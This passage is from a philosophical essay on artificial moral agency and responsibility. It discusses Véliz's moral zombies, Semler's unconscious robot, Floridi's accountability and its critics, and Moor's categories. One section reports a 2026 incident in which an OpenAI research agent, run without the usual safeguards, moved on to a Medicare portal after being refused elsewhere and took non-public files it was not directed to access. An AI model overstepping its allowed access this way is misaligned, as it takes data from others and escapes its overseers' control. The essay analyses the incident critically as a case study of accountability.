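This is convincing for punishment. If a court locked a robot in a cell and the robot did not mind, the sentence would only look like punishment. But someone can deserve praise without being able to enjoy it. We praise a soldier who died saving his friends, although he can no longer be proud of it. This example does not show that an unconscious being could deserve praise, because the soldier was conscious when he saved them.

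We can also hold people accountable without punishing them, by asking them to explain themselves, repair the damage and behave differently in future. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* describes possible military robots that could respond to human criticism and blame but could not feel pain. Himma could answer that criticism would only correct such a robot, as marking a message as junk corrects a spam filter. To tell correction from accountability, we would need to know whether the robot recognised that the criticism was justified, and it is not obvious that this recognition requires feeling.

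His conclusion leaves artificial moral agency possible but makes it depend on whether machines can be conscious, a question that is no easier to answer.

### Véliz's moral zombies

In *Moral zombies*, Véliz (2021) tries to explain why moral agency requires feeling. A moral zombie would behave as we do in moral matters, giving to charity, defending people against injustice, and sometimes insulting or betraying them, but it would never feel guilt, sympathy or joy. She thinks we can imagine such a creature, but that it makes no sense to call it a moral agent. She calls algorithms functional moral zombies because they resemble this creature in some of their tasks, such as choosing job applicants.

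Véliz's clearest example is a woman who asks a moral zombie to stop stepping on her foot because it hurts. The zombie moves, but Véliz doubts that a being that has never felt pain is responding to the woman's reason.

This doubt rests on two claims. The first is that to know what hurting someone means, you must know what it is like to be hurt. The second, which Véliz takes from David Hume, is that beliefs alone do not move us to act morally and that we also need sentiments. Before we act, we imagine how other people will feel, and we flinch or take pleasure at the thought. She compares this to having a moral laboratory inside us. In a being without feelings, she says, "values" could only be items on a list, each with a number for its importance.

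Véliz thinks a moral agent doesn't need to have felt every kind of pain, because some sense of what pleasure and pain are like is enough. A man can sympathise with a woman in labour, for example.

Several of her other arguments are more about the algorithms of the time than about sentience. She says that we can only program an algorithm, not persuade it with good reasons, and that a killer robot could not become a pacifist after thinking about the consequences of its actions. But people can now sometimes get a language model to change its answer by typing a good objection. She also argues that programmers can give machines only substitutes for moral reasons. A program told not to make people cry, for instance, would not vaccinate children, and the programmers would never finish adding exceptions. This is a good objection to writing ethics as a list of rules, but it cannot be an objection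 to moral zombies, which by definition behave as well as we do, so her case against them depends on the woman's foot.

### Semler's robot

Semler imagines computer scientists asking a group of philosophers to help them build a robot that is a moral agent. They can give it any ability except consciousness. She argues that they could succeed because moral agency requires four capacities, none of which needs consciousness.

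The standard account of action requires beliefs, desires and intentions, and Semler argues that none of these requires consciousness. Kaitlyn relies on her belief that Switzerland is a country when she packs her passport for Zurich, but the belief does not feel like anything. Thea wants a marker so that she can write on the whiteboard, and wanting it may not feel like anything either. Some philosophers define desire in terms of pleasure, but Semler replies that if satisfying a desire causes pleasure, the pleasure must be distinct from the desire. An intention, such as the intention to raise an arm, also need not feel like anything.

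These examples show that a conscious person can have beliefs and desires that she does not feel, but not that a being could have them if it never felt anything. A banknote in a drawer is money even though nobody is spending it, but it would not be money if nobody ever spent money. John Searle similarly held that an unconscious state counts as mental only because it could in principle become conscious. Semler's partial answer is that none of the most popular theories of belief requires consciousness, since they define beliefs as internal representations, as patterns of behaviour, or by their causes and effects. Her opponent therefore needs to offer a different theory of belief rather than rely on the intuition that a being without consciousness can't have beliefs.

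**Moral concepts.** For Semler, having a concept means being able to use it accurately and flexibly. Someone who can think that dogs are cute and cats are scary should also be able to think that cats are cute and dogs are scary. Someone with moral concepts should be able to tell a moral rule from a convention. Concepts such as subtraction, democracy and equality do not depend on any particular feeling, and you can understand that sandpaper is rough without having touched any.

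Pain is a harder case, because it is a feeling. Semler distinguishes a first-personal concept of pain, which includes what pain is like, from a third-personal one, which we use to think about other people's pain. The robot could have the third-personal concept. It could know that people in pain want the pain to stop, that causing pain is bad, and how pain changes what people do. She thinks this is enough for the robot to know and meet its obligations.

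Semler defends this against Raffaele Rodogno, who thinks that we cannot fully grasp moral wrongness without moral emotions. He compares someone who lacks them to a blind woman with a device that identifies the light frequency of whatever she touches. She could draw many correct conclusions about colours but, according to Rodogno, could not grasp how colours affect our moods. Semler answers that the woman could learn that blue calms people and even work out that red might suggest anger, because blood and fire are red. She also appeals to Frank Jackson's story of Mary, a scientist who knows every physical fact about colour but has lived in a black-and-white room. Philosophers disagree about whether Mary learns anything when she first sees something red, but Semler says they take it for granted that she already had the concept of red.

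Semler divides responsiveness to moral reasons into noticing morally relevant facts, treating them as reasons, and changing one's decision when the reasons change. Suppose Aleks can take a short way home that would injure a bystander or a longer way that would injure nobody. He must notice the bystander, count the injury against the short route, and be ready to take that route if the bystander leaves. People often notice another person's pain by sympathising, but they can also read about it or recognise its signs in the nervous system. In her view, an agent must get the information, but it doesn't matter how.

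Véliz says a moral agent must feel the pull of reasons. Semler accepts that people often do, and that this helps them act quickly and well. But if we learned that someone had made a long series of good, flexible moral decisions without any feelings influencing her, we would not conclude that she had ignored the reasons. Feelings can also mislead us, as when fear makes a soldier shoot too soon.

Semler describes moral understanding using a list of abilities that Alison Hills proposed. Someone who understands why an act is wrong can follow an explanation of its wrongness, give one in her own words, and reach the right conclusion in similar new cases. None of these abilities seems to require feeling.

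Some philosophers think that moral understanding requires *affective* empathy (sharing another person's feelings), not just *cognitive* empathy (working out what those feelings are). They point to psychopaths, who can have a great deal of cognitive empathy and still treat people appallingly. Semler replies that psychopaths may be moral agents who behave badly, or may fall short of moral agency because they are also bad at governing themselves by reasons. Véliz, by contrast, cites evidence that psychopaths who can tolerate more pain tend to be more callous. We can't infer from that correlation whether a being that felt no pain could reason its way to decent behaviour.

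### What the robot does not know about pain

Semler's argument is weakest when she moves from having the concept of pain to understanding why pain matters. Suppose the robot works in a hospital and must decide which of two patients to help first. One is under a general anaesthetic, and her arm jerks when the surgeon cuts, but she feels nothing. The other cannot move because of a muscle relaxant, but his anaesthetic has worn off and he feels everything.

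The robot can learn from textbooks how to help the man, and it can explain that patients care about the feeling and not the movement. But if we ask why the feeling matters, it can say only that people in pain want the pain to stop. They want it to stop because of what pain is like, which the robot does not know, so its explanation leaves out the reason the feeling matters.

Jackson's story about Mary does not remove the problem. Some philosophers respond to it by saying that Mary gains a second concept of red when she leaves the room. If they are right, the robot's concept of pain is like Mary's first concept of red. It may let the robot apply the word "pain" correctly but leave out what makes pain bad.

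Semler answers that nobody has to share an experience to understand its moral importance. Mel, who has only been sad in ordinary ways, should not claim to know from this what depression is like. Someone who has never been a refugee can still see why it matters that another person is one. We know that it is wrong to make an octopus suffer, although we cannot imagine how an octopus feels. But all these people have felt something. Mel knows what it is to feel bad and can recognise depression as a much worse thing of the same general kind, whereas the robot has no feelings of its own to start from. Semler acknowledges this objection, which she associates with Véliz, and concedes that her claim is partly speculative because no being yet exists that has moral understanding but lacks consciousness.

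She then says that her opponents must explain why knowing that pain is bad is not enough for understanding wrongness, and why having felt some pain would help. The hospital case suggests an answer to both. Someone who has been in pain knows what patients are objecting to, which the robot does not know even though it knows that they object.

The robot might still be a moral agent. Imagine a woman born without taste or smell who plans menus for a restaurant. She has learned from recipes and reviews what people enjoy, and her menus are excellent. She does not know what is good about good food, but we could still blame her if she served a dish that she knew the guests would hate. Similarly, a robot that knew it was hurting a patient and carried on for no good reason might do wrong, even if it did not know what pain is like.

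How much the gap matters also depends on which moral theory is true. If only pleasure and suffering matter in themselves, the robot would fail to understand why anything matters at all. If it is also wrong in itself to break a promise or divide money unfairly, the robot might understand those wrongs as well as we do. Semler presents her conclusion as a claim about moral agency in general, but it is more secure on some moral theories than on others.

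### Could a being without feelings care?

A robot might know what it ought to do and still not be motivated to do it. Véliz thinks that nothing would matter to a robot without feelings. Semler replies that most philosophers reject *psychological egoism*, the view that everything we do is ultimately for our own benefit. If people sometimes help others because it is right and not because it will make them feel good, then acting morally does not require the prospect of feeling good. The robot would need some other source of motivation, and she suggests that it could desire that other people are well off. It might even be less selfish than we are, since it would get no pleasure from satisfying its own desires.

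This is a better reply to the egoist than to Véliz. An exhausted father may get up for his crying baby without expecting to enjoy it, but he still cares about the baby, and for Hume, caring is a sentiment. Semler has to say that the robot's desire is a state that causes it to help people, whether or not it feels like anything. She is right that the robot can have a desire in that sense, but perhaps W, the artificial figure in the hospital story that steadily pursued 37°C, can too.

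Semler could say that the robot is different because it also has moral beliefs. It wants to help the patient because it believes helping is right, and it would stop if it came to believe the treatment was cruel. This difference is real and seems enough to say that the robot acts for a moral reason, but it is harder to settle whether the robot also cares.

A more general objection is that Semler has described something useful but not a genuine moral agent. Someone might insist, for example, that only conscious intentional actions make a being a real source of moral action. She replies that this might awkwardly turn everything people do without conscious thought into a failure of moral agency. On that view, an experienced nurse who checks a label out of habit would not be acting as a moral agent.

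This reply defeats the claim that each act must be conscious, but it leaves open whether the agent must be. Someone who thinks moral agents must be conscious can say that the nurse's habit counts because she has experiences and could think about what she is doing. Semler separates these questions at the start of her paper by distinguishing having the capacity for moral agency from exercising it on a particular occasion.

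She also accepts that her argument won't convince some philosophers, because they explain responsibility in terms of emotions such as resentment and guilt. They may hold that the robot is not responsible even if it passes every test of reasoning. So her argument works best for those who already think responsibility depends on recognising and responding to reasons. For them, it shows that the claim that responsibility requires consciousness needs a separate defence.

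### Companies as a test case

Companies may be a real example of moral agents that are not conscious. People often say that a company lied or cheated its customers. LeBar (2019) notes that including companies in the moral community is uncontroversial if this only means that they consist of people. The more interesting claim, which he says is also widely accepted, is that General Motors itself is a member, in addition to its employees. Gunnar Björnsson and Kendy Hess defend this view. Among other things, they require a full moral agent to be able to act freely in some relevant sense and to recognise and act on moral considerations.

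An example shows why someone might treat a company as an agent in its own right. Three hospital directors must decide whether to warn patients about a medicine. They agree to send a warning if the medicine is dangerous and the warning would arrive in time to help.

| | Is it dangerous? | Would a warning arrive in time? | Should we send it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Director B | Yes | No | No |
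| Director C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the directors vote on the two questions and act on the answers, the hospital sends the warning, although two of the three think that it should not. The decision follows from the hospital's procedure and the reasons it has accepted. Christian List and Philip Pettit, whose definition of an agent includes organised groups, use puzzles like this to argue that such groups can have judgements of their own.

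Hardly anyone thinks that a firm itself feels anything. Kendy Hess's *Does the Machine Need a Ghost?* (2018) considers three increasingly strict versions of Kant's requirements for moral agency and concludes that firms can nevertheless meet them all. Hess argues that firms can act on principles that everyone could follow, give themselves such principles out of respect for the moral law, and use what empathy reveals to guide what they do.

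But only the staff feel the empathy. A hospital can know what pain is like only in the sense that it employs people who do, and they can object if a policy is cruel. Someone who thinks that moral agency requires consciousness can therefore say that a company relies on its members' consciousness. Semler recognises this reply and does not rest her argument on companies.

If companies are moral agents, then a moral agent need not itself be conscious. But companies are run by conscious people, so they do not show that there could be moral agents in a world without consciousness. We would need a company whose directors and staff were all programs to show that, and our doubts about the robot would apply to that company too.

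Language models complicate this slightly, because they also depend on what conscious people know. They learn about pain from many descriptions by people who have felt it. But those people take no part in what a model does with their descriptions, whereas a nurse can refuse to carry out the hospital's policy. If a company is a moral agent because the people in it are conscious, it probably matters that those people take part in what it does.

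### Moral agents that nobody can wrong

Many philosophers think that only a conscious being can be a moral patient. If they are right, and Semler is right that a moral agent need not be conscious, then a robot could be a moral agent with duties to us even though we had no duties to it, because it would not be a moral patient.

Floridi and Sanders thought pure agents, which are moral agents but not moral patients, were unrealistic because they would have to be unaffected by anything. Himma claimed only that moral agents are usually, if not always, moral patients. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency* (Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore, 2025) suggests that future AI systems might be moral agents without being moral patients.

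They develop the idea with three toasters. The first can burn your hand. The second has a warning light because its designers wanted to prevent burns. The third would turn on its light because it had worked out that it ought to warn you. Only the third does anything like moral deliberation, and its abilities are so narrow that it would hardly count as a moral agent. But a system that could weigh moral considerations across a wide range of new situations might count as a limited moral agent, even without consciousness. If moral patients must be able to consciously register harm to their interests, that system would not be a moral patient.

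Formosa and colleagues explore what would follow if moral agency did not require consciousness, but they do not argue that it doesn't. They think current AI systems are not even genuine agents. They also admit that tying moral patiency to consciousness needs more defence, since some people think we have duties to ecosystems.

Part of their disagreement with Floridi and Sanders is about what "pure agent" means. If it means an agent that nothing can affect, a robot is not one, because it can be damaged. But a teapot can be damaged too, and few people think that it can be wronged. If a pure agent is instead a moral agent that cannot be wronged, someone who rejects Floridi's view that everything has some moral worth has no reason to think that pure agents are impossible just because they can be damaged.

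Companies may already have moral duties without moral rights, which makes a robot in that position seem less strange. Even philosophers who hold companies responsible for what they do mostly deny that we owe them anything for their own sake. If a company closes, we worry about its employees and customers, not about the company. Hess (2013), in *If You Tickle Us*, argues that companies can be moral agents without being persons entitled to the rights we reserve for human beings.

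Others would deny that something can be a moral agent without being conscious. Torrance, in *Ethics and consciousness in artificial agents*, examines what he calls the Organic view, on which current computer technology is unlikely to produce sentience. On this view, artificial agents without sentience could be neither full moral agents nor proper objects of moral concern for their own sake. Mogensen, in *Once More Without Feeling*, discusses whether autonomy could give a being moral standing without consciousness, and points out that on some plausible views autonomy entails consciousness. If one of those views is right and moral agents must be autonomous, then moral agents must be conscious.

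Semler's account of desire creates another difficulty for the idea. On her account, the robot must have real desires to act for moral reasons. But on one familiar theory of well-being, your well-being consists in getting what you want. If the robot really wants its patients to recover and we switch it off before it can help them, we frustrate that desire and may have done something bad to it. We could reply that desires without feelings do not count towards anyone's well-being, but then we would have to explain why such desires can make the robot a moral agent without giving it any interests.

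## Being the source of a harm and answering for it

When someone wrongs us, we usually want more than an explanation of how it happened. If the secretary deleted the hospital's warning out of spite, the woman may want him to admit it, apologise and lose his job, but it would be absurd for her to want any of this from the learning filter. Floridi discusses several objections to counting artificial agents as moral agents, including that they lack goals, intentions and freedom. He thinks the only strong objection is that we cannot hold an artificial agent responsible for what it does.

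### The responsibility objection

Floridi concedes that it would be ridiculous to praise or blame a program, but he asks what this proves. Sometimes blaming a person would be unfair. If the hospital had put "Newsletter" in the subject line, for example, the secretary could not easily have known what he was deleting. In other cases blame makes no sense, as when an umbrella breaks in the wind, because an umbrella is not the kind of thing that could deserve blame. The objection is that artificial agents are like the umbrella, because a moral agent must be something we could in principle put on trial, and a mail filter is not.

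Floridi replies that finding the source of an act is different from judging whether the source deserves blame. His opponent can accept this and still say that the first task is pointless without the second, so "moral agent" might as well mean "morally responsible agent". Floridi thinks this wrongly assumes that every judgement about what ought to happen is a judgement about who is responsible, which he calls a "juridical fallacy".

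He is right that the assumption is false. Air accident investigators work to prevent future accidents, not to apportion blame, and their reports contain many recommendations about what airlines ought to do. But they will name a cracked bolt as a cause as readily as a tired pilot, and a bolt is not a moral agent. So we can say a great deal about what ought to change without blaming anyone, but this does not by itself give us a reason to call the source of the trouble a moral agent.

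### Children, rescue dogs and Oedipus

Floridi gives examples of sources that do not deserve praise or blame, beginning with young children. Good parents tell a small child that hitting is wrong long before she is responsible for what she does, and Floridi takes this to mean that they already see her as the source of a moral act. Someone might object that children are special because they will become responsible later, so he adds the search-and-rescue dog, which will never become responsible, since finding a buried skier is only a game to it.

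Floridi's last example is Oedipus, who tried hard to avoid killing his father and marrying his mother but did both without knowing it. Floridi says that Oedipus is not responsible for these evils, although he is their only source, and that this tension makes the story tragic.

A critic can accept all three descriptions. Both sides agree that something, such as an avalanche, can be the source of good or harm without deserving praise or blame. They disagree about whether such a source is a moral agent, and Floridi's assertion that toddlers and dogs are moral agents will not persuade those who deny it. Oedipus is the only uncontroversial moral agent of the three, and he is an adult who is responsible for most of what he does. He can remain a moral agent when he is not responsible for a particular act, as a surgeon remains a surgeon while asleep, but this does not show that something that can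 never be responsible is a moral agent.

Oedipus also responds to what he has done, blinding himself in horror when he learns the truth. The philosopher Bernard Williams described a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver will feel something that a bystander does not, which Williams called agent-regret, and we would think less of him if he didn't. Agent-regret supports Floridi's claim that being the source of a harm can matter morally even when nobody is to blame. But it matters in this way to someone who can see the act as his own and may want to make amends, and Floridi's definition of a moral agent requires neither ability.

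### Accountability and its sanctions

Floridi calls an agent *accountable* if it is the source of a morally good or evil effect. To be morally responsible as well, the agent needs the right intentional states. Oedipus lacked these when he killed a stranger on the road, not knowing that the man was his father. In everyday English, "accountable" suggests having to explain what one did, but Floridi's sense does not require this, so a filter that cannot explain anything may still be fully accountable.

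He thinks we can censure accountable agents without blaming them, and he derives three sanctions for artificial agents from the ways societies treat people who break their rules.

| What societies do to people | Floridi's equivalent for artificial agents | Applied to the learning filter |
|---|---|---|
| Mild social censure, to monitor and change behaviour | Monitoring and modification | Someone checks what it deletes and corrects its settings |
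| Isolation | Removal to a disconnected part of the infosphere | Someone cuts it off from the mailbox |
| Capital punishment | Deletion without a backup | Someone erases it and every copy |

Floridi points out that antivirus programs already do roughly this to infected files, offering to repair, quarantine or delete them. He suggests that it may be time to consider agencies for policing artificial agents, as societies once had to create police forces and courts for people. He also thinks codes of conduct could apply to programs. In 1992 the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society, adopted a code whose eight general principles include avoiding harm and respecting privacy. Floridi thinks all eight make sense for artificial agents and that designers could write them into a program's specification.

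The sanctions are harder to apply to a language model than to the filter, because it is unclear what we should sanction. The woman's agent is one use of a model that may be handling millions of other people's mail. If she disconnects it from her mailbox, the model keeps running elsewhere. If the company retrains the model, the change affects every mailbox, including those where it made no mistakes. Deleting the model without a backup would end every use of it because of a mistake in one. That is a sensible way to treat a defective product, but it does not look much like censure of whoever did the harm.

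### Is this more than finding a cause and repairing it?

Fritz, Brandt and colleagues argue in *Moral agency without responsibility?* that Floridi adds nothing by calling computer systems moral agents. They point out that chainsaws, rabid dogs and falling roof tiles can also injure people, but nobody calls a chainsaw a moral agent. We can reprogram or switch off a faulty program, and investigate every link in a chain of causes, without calling the program or each link a moral agent. They conclude that "moral agent" is an empty term once we separate it from responsibility.

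Floridi says that re-engineering a program does not punish it, just as building higher banks to prevent a flood does not punish a river. This comparison is some evidence against his view that programs can be accountable, since nobody concludes that the river is accountable.

He could answer that the learning filter passes his three tests for agents, while a river does not. But, as with the leaking postbox, this shows only that we have to keep watching a program that learns, not that it has done wrong.

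Calling the filter a moral agent could also remind us that its errors matter to people and not just to engineers, but we already have other ways of saying this. A dangerous drug, for example, matters morally, and regulators monitor it, change its dose or withdraw it from sale. These steps closely resemble Floridi's three sanctions, but a drug is not an agent in his sense.

When a person does wrong, we can ask them to answer for it, as well as finding the cause and repairing it. The woman can ask the secretary why he deleted the message. He can give reasons, and she can reject them. He can admit that he was careless, promise to read her mail properly and then keep the promise. If he does, she may forgive him. Some of these exchanges also change how he behaves, as adjusting a filter does, but they have other purposes too. She may want an apology even if he is retiring and will never handle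 her mail again. Floridi's concept of accountability leaves these exchanges out. He would say, correctly, that they belong to responsibility, but accountability then seems to consist of little more than causation and repair.

### Does the language-model agent meet the conditions for responsibility?

It is less obvious that we could never hold a language-model agent responsible, because it can at least produce reasons and apologies. Christian List and Philip Pettit, whose definition of an agent was broad enough for a simple robot, set a higher standard for responsibility. Dai quotes their three conditions, which they regard as necessary and jointly sufficient:

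1. **Normative significance:** the agent faces a choice in which it could do something good or bad, right or wrong.
2. **Judgmental capacity:** the agent has the understanding, and the access to evidence, that it needs to judge the options.
3. **Relevant control:** the agent has the control that it needs to choose between them.

The mail story clearly meets the first condition. Whether to keep or delete a medical warning is a significant choice, although the agent may not have registered it as one.

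The second condition requires both evidence and understanding. The agent had some of the evidence, since it processed the text of the warning, but it may have lacked some, for example if nothing in the mailbox mentioned her operation. Whether it had the understanding depends on what it takes to grasp a moral reason, and perhaps on whether that requires consciousness. Dai leaves this open, but allows that a language model may be able to judge which of two texts is morally better, and that current or future systems may represent complex moral judgements.

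She has more doubts about control. A model can generate the sentence "it would be wrong to delete this" without being able to do anything about the message. She concludes that if a model controls anything, it is the text it generates. This was a fair point about the research she was discussing in 2024, which mostly gave models imaginary dilemmas and recorded their answers. It does not apply to an agent with permission to delete mail, because some of the text this agent generates is commands. When it generates the command to delete, the message disappears, and it could have generated the command to keep it instead. Whether this amounts to choosing is a further question, but the agent has the means to carry out its judgements.

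Dai's next point still holds after this change. She argues that even if a model were responsible for each text it generates, it would not be responsible for broader patterns of harm. Suppose a million people use the same mail agent, each receives one urgent medical warning, and the agent deletes one warning in every thousand. A thousand people then miss a warning. The agent had no information in any session about the other people affected, and no session involved a choice about a thousand people. If anyone chose to accept that number, it was the company that tested the agent, learned its error rate and released it.

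She also asks how we could hold a model responsible even if it deserved blame. She takes holding someone responsible to involve a penalty or some other step meant to shape their future behaviour. We could try to improve the model, but we would need to know how it should have behaved, and a model might be as good as anyone could make it and still cause harm.

To see why this matters, suppose, with the same numbers, that human secretaries would have deleted three warnings in every thousand and that nobody knows how to build a better agent. Replacing the secretaries was then a good decision, and there is nothing to correct. But a thousand people have missed a warning, and they may reasonably want someone to tell them so, explain the decision and perhaps pay for their treatment. The agent cannot do most of this, because it owns nothing to pay them with and cannot commit the company to anything.

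List and Pettit developed their conditions to find out whether organised groups can be responsible, and the company meets them more clearly than its product does. The company faces a significant choice about whether to release the agent, employs people who can judge the risks, and can delay or withdraw the release. Dai suggests studying AI systems as outcomes of collective decisions, and asking whether those decisions were correct and whether the people who made them had the right to do so. She compares this to medical malpractice, where we hold a doctor to account by judging what she did against the standards of her profession, not by deciding whether she is a bad person.

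### Do the makers escape blame?

If a company can say that its mail agent is a moral agent and that the agent caused a harm, people may stop asking what the company did. Fritz and colleagues worry about this. Floridi's artificial agents are accountable but not responsible, so when one causes harm, people looking for someone responsible may settle on something that cannot be responsible. Fritz and colleagues think this creates bad incentives, because we may too quickly excuse the people who are responsible.

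Floridi agrees that it is often perfectly appropriate to hold programmers to account, and he does not say that calling a program accountable makes its designer any less responsible. An act can have more than one source. But the benefits he claims for his theory do raise the worry that responsible people will be overlooked. He says that it lets us "stop the regress" of looking for the responsible individual, and that we will be less likely to assign responsibility at any cost. These are benefits when nobody is responsible, but stopping the search is a mistake when somebody is, and we often cannot tell which is the case until we have searched.

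He does have good reasons to think that the search sometimes fails. Teams write most software, managers decide what the teams should build, and much of the code comes from elsewhere. Other people maintain the program for years, and it may interact with other programs in ways that nobody could foresee. Fritz and colleagues describe much the same difficulty. When a system that learns from data harms people, they count eight candidates for responsibility:

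- the system itself
- its users
- the managers who chose it
- their organisation
- the data scientists
- the people whose data trained it
- the software engineers
- the developers of the underlying algorithm

When an artificial agent causes harm, nearly everyone involved has an excuse. For example, the users may have to work with a system they do not understand, and the engineers could not foresee what it would learn.

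The excuse that nobody could foresee what the machine would do is strongest for programs that change themselves. Floridi and Sanders's *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* requires moral agents to be able to change their own rules. In reply, Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf's *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* imagined a program whose controlling table of instructions is fully modifiable. They gave it versions of learning and intentionality, and supposed that it meets all of Floridi and Sanders's conditions for moral agency. They concluded that its designer still "retains strong moral responsibility" for how it behaves.

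This seems right if we are careful about what the designer is responsible for. The designers of the learning filter could not have predicted that it would delete this particular message, but they could easily have predicted that it would sometimes delete something important. They could have made it move doubtful messages to a folder instead of erasing them. Someone whose pet tiger attacks a neighbour is not excused because they could not predict which neighbour it would attack. Unpredictability can therefore excuse designers from blame for a specific act, but the less predictable a program is, the more carefully they need to limit beforehand the damage it can do.

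Designers are not necessarily responsible for every harm their program causes. If they limited the program carefully, warned its users and watched how it behaved, it might still cause a harm for which nobody deserves blame. Such accidents already happen in human life, and Floridi is right that we should not invent a culprit. But we would find out that nobody was to blame by examining what the designers did, and calling the program a moral agent would not help with that.

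Fritz and colleagues also examine two theories that try to include machines without neglecting people. Deborah Johnson, who earlier called computers moral entities but not moral agents, later described a "triadic" agency. Users want something done, designers build a program to do it, and the program helps to bring it about. The program has causal agency, but only the people have intentions, so only they can be responsible. Fritz and colleagues think this is almost entirely correct, but they object that Johnson uses "agency" for people, for programs and for the two combined, which may mislead readers. They suggest calling the program a "factor", "cause" or "actor". The first two words are clearer than "agent", but "actor" seems no better.

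The philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek thinks that moral agency emerges when people and machines interact, and belongs to neither alone. Fritz and colleagues apply this idea to a program that Amazon developed to rate job applicants. It marked down CVs containing the word "women's" and graduates of two women's colleges. A recruiter who relied on it would see the applicants through its ratings, so her decision would not be entirely her own. But Fritz and colleagues object that if moral agency always belongs to the combination of person and machine, we can no longer attribute responsibility to anyone in particular.

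Verbeek himself holds that designers bear great responsibility, and we can generally still blame individuals for their part in shared acts. If two people carry a piano downstairs and one lets go to answer his phone, we can blame him. Fritz and colleagues raise a stronger objection when they ask where the individual's freedom to let go or hold on comes from, since Verbeek treats this freedom too as a result of the interaction.

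Floridi answers the worry about makers by arguing that they have a duty of stewardship. He says information ethics applies to those who make parts of the world as well as those who use it. He compares these makers to demiurges, the craftsmen-gods of Greek philosophy, who are responsible for the existence and well-being of what they create. On this view, the designers of a mail agent must look after the agent and the people and data it will affect, and they still have this duty when the agent acts by itself.

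In principle, stewardship answers the charge that Floridi's theory excuses makers, because people can be to blame for neglecting a duty. It is less useful in practice, because it does not tell us which of the eight candidates had to do what. A parent's duty to a child falls on one or two people, but hundreds may have worked on a language model, and each could reasonably think that someone else was looking after it. To be effective, stewardship needs rules that assign particular people or companies specific tasks, such as testing a system, monitoring it and reporting what it does.

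### An agent in a Medicare portal

A 2026 case shows how far the source of an act can be from those who answer for it. According to the timeline in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), OpenAI had assigned an internal agent to research medical spending. The agent ran without the usual safeguards on the company's public models. Early on 19 June, Australian time, after failing to reach non-public data at another Australian institution, it entered a statistics portal of Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public files. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent accessed patients' records.

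The company's security team had documented the incident by 12 August. On 10 September it emailed a public tip-off inbox at Services Australia, the agency in charge of Medicare. Staff saw the email the next day, and the Prime Minister's office took nine days to learn of the incident. On 6 October Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, flew in to appear before a parliamentary inquiry and opened with an apology. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reported that Sam Altman, the company's head, had declined to appear.

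Kwon described the agent's part in two ways. In his opening statement, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026), he said that "our models accessed Australian government websites in ways they were not directed to". This makes the models the source, much as Floridi would. Later, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, he said that agents can be "used in an accidental way, which is what happened here". This makes the agent something like a tool that slipped. The first description seems more accurate, because nobody at OpenAI chose the portal. The agent moved on to it after failing to find what it was looking for on the first site.

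On Floridi's theory, the agent is very probably accountable. It interacted with the websites, took many steps without further instructions, and changed its approach when one failed, which makes it adaptable if we watch only its behaviour. It was also capable of doing harm, even if the harm here was small. We should therefore monitor it, modify it or disconnect it, and OpenAI did something of this kind. Kwon told the inquiry that the company now monitors its models in real time during tests, with an alarm for unauthorised internet use. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports his claim that this had allowed the company to alert New South Wales to another incident within 48 hours. Fritz and colleagues could fairly point out that the company did all this without calling the agent a moral agent.

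It is less certain whether the agent meets List and Pettit's conditions. Taking non-public files is a significant choice, and the agent had enough control to stop at the public ones, but its capacity to judge is in doubt. A person who finds a door locked usually understands that the owner wants to keep people out, whereas a system that aims only at completing its task may treat the lock as one more obstacle. To know which description fits the agent, we would need evidence about how it processed the first site's refusal, beyond the fact that it went on to a second.

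OpenAI itself decided to run an agent without the usual safeguards where it could reach other people's websites. After documenting the incident, its staff waited at least 29 days to report it. No artificial agent was the source of that delay. Kwon said the company had wanted to establish more of the facts first. When the committee asked why OpenAI had not gone directly to ministers, he said his colleagues had seen "a technical situation" and looked for technical people to contact. He called this "not good enough".

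Kwon's explanation bears on whether accountability involves more than causing a harm and repairing it. Finding a weakness, stopping the agent and telling the technicians at the other end is a reasonable way to repair a harm, but the Australians thought that OpenAI also owed them an explanation, and Kwon agreed. He was probably not personally to blame for what the agent did in June, but he could speak for the company. He could concede that OpenAI had acted badly and promise that in future it would notify people at once, even before it understood everything that had happened, whereas an apology generated by the agent would not have committed anyone to anything.

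The case also supports a modest version of the worry about makers. OpenAI did not use the agent's independence as an excuse in front of the committee, but it may still avoid a penalty. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the agent broke no current law, that the police had opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, and that OpenAI will probably face no consequences for the incident.

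On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review into the incident. According to Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*, the government plans to make AI companies report such incidents and to create a regulator that can impose significant penalties. It will also consider a new criminal offence of "failure to prevent", according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said that nobody should be able to argue that they did not know the computer was "loaded". The comparison with a gun captures the owner's duty to take care, but an AI agent, unlike a gun, can look for a second target when it misses the first.

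Britain already has an offence of this kind for bribery. If an employee pays a bribe to win business for a company, the company is guilty too, unless it had adequate procedures to prevent bribery. The employee is the source of the act, and the company answers for failing to stop it. But the employee has also committed a crime, which an AI agent cannot do under present law because crimes usually require a guilty mind. A new offence would therefore have to define what the company should have prevented in terms of the agent's actions rather than its intentions. Floridi's concept of accountability identifies acts in the same way. A legislator could use his distinction between the source of an act and those responsible for it, and still describe the agent as a cause and the company as the party that must answer.

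## Categories between tool and full moral agent

The agent that entered the Medicare portal seems to have been more than a tool, but it could not answer for what it did. Some philosophers have proposed categories between the tool and the full moral agent. Others think we should stop sorting machines this way.

### Moor's four kinds of ethical agent

The philosopher James Moor, in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009), sorted agents by how ethics enters into what they do:

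- **Ethical-impact agents** have good or bad effects on people, whether or not anyone intended them. A digital watch is one if it gets its owner to appointments on time.
- **Implicit ethical agents** have ethical considerations, usually about safety, in their design. A cash machine checks that the customer has the money and often limits how much she can withdraw in a day.
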